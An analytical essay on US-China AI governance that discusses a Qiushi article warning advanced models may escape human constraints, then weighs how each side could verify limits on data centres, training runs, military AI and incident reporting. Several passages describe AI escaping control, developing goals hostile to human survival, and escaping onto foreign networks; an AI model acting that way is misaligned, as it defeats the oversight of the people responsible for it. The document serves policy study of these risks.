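Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published an essay on the global governance of AI. It warns that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints. An "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, could, it says, lead models to develop goals that conflict with human expectations and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

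Before the essay appeared, The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) had reported in September that Chinese policymakers were preparing for some of the dangers that American developers describe. An essay in the Party's own journal makes it safer for Chinese officials and researchers to raise the subject, and harder for Americans to argue that Beijing doesn't take it seriously.

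The essay is weaker evidence of a change in policy. Some readers take it as the journal's own view, and it contains no call to slow down. It also suits a government that wants a bigger role in setting international rules. Chinese developers are openly discussing models that train themselves, and jacquesthibs has the impression that they expect AI to match human abilities but have not thought much about AI that far surpasses them. If Beijing began to limit research on self-training models at home, that would be stronger evidence of its intentions than the essay is.

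### What the two governments could verify

Nothing announced in 2026 gives either country a way to check what the other does. How much each could check depends on what the other promises.

| Promise | What the other side could check | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| limit the largest data centres | buildings, cooling and power supply, from satellite images | smaller sites, and which chips are inside |
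| limit large training runs | chip counts and computing records, if inspectors are let in | undeclared sites and false records |
| test models before release | the finished model, by running its own tests | models that a company or an army uses only internally |
| report serious incidents | incidents with victims outside the developer | anything that stays inside a laboratory |
| keep humans in military decisions | published doctrine and, at most, demonstrations | what the software does in a war |

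Very large data centres are the easiest to verify, because nobody can hide a building that uses as much power as a city. Training runs are harder. Biden's Diffusion Rule put the frontier at 10^26 operations, which would take nearly 50,000 H100s about two months. By the US government's own measure of chip performance, a little over 13,000 GB300s could do the same work:

- 790 million ÷ 60,000 = about 13,200 chips
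- 13,200 × 2 kilowatts = about 26 megawatts

A satellite could detect a 26-megawatt data centre, but many data centres are that size and look much the same from above. To find out whether one was training a powerful model or streaming video, inspectors would need access to the site or tamper-proof records from its chips. Beijing has already objected to the idea of tracking devices in Nvidia's chips, and neither country is likely to welcome the other's inspectors into its best laboratories.

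A promise to keep humans in charge of military AI is almost impossible to verify, because a drone's owner can change its software in minutes to let it attack without an operator's approval. The promise can still be useful if each side fears that its own machines could start a war by mistake, because each then has a reason to keep it whatever the other does.

Inspections would also tell each side more about the other's progress. In the race model, this usually increases the danger, but that result applies to teams without an agreement. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams that trust each other could agree to take more precautions than they would choose separately, and note that secrecy makes such agreements harder to reach. Inspectors might also be able to confirm that a limit holds without learning much about how an AI model works, for instance by counting chips.

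The incident channel needs the least verification, since a country whose AI has escaped onto foreign networks usually wants help stopping it. To use the channel, the governments would have to name the offices at each end, agree on a few kinds of incident that always require a call, and rehearse. Thorbecke also proposes connecting companies and researchers directly, so they could share safety information without waiting for diplomats. Either government could object that a warning might reveal what its best models can do, so the first calls will probably be about models that are already public.
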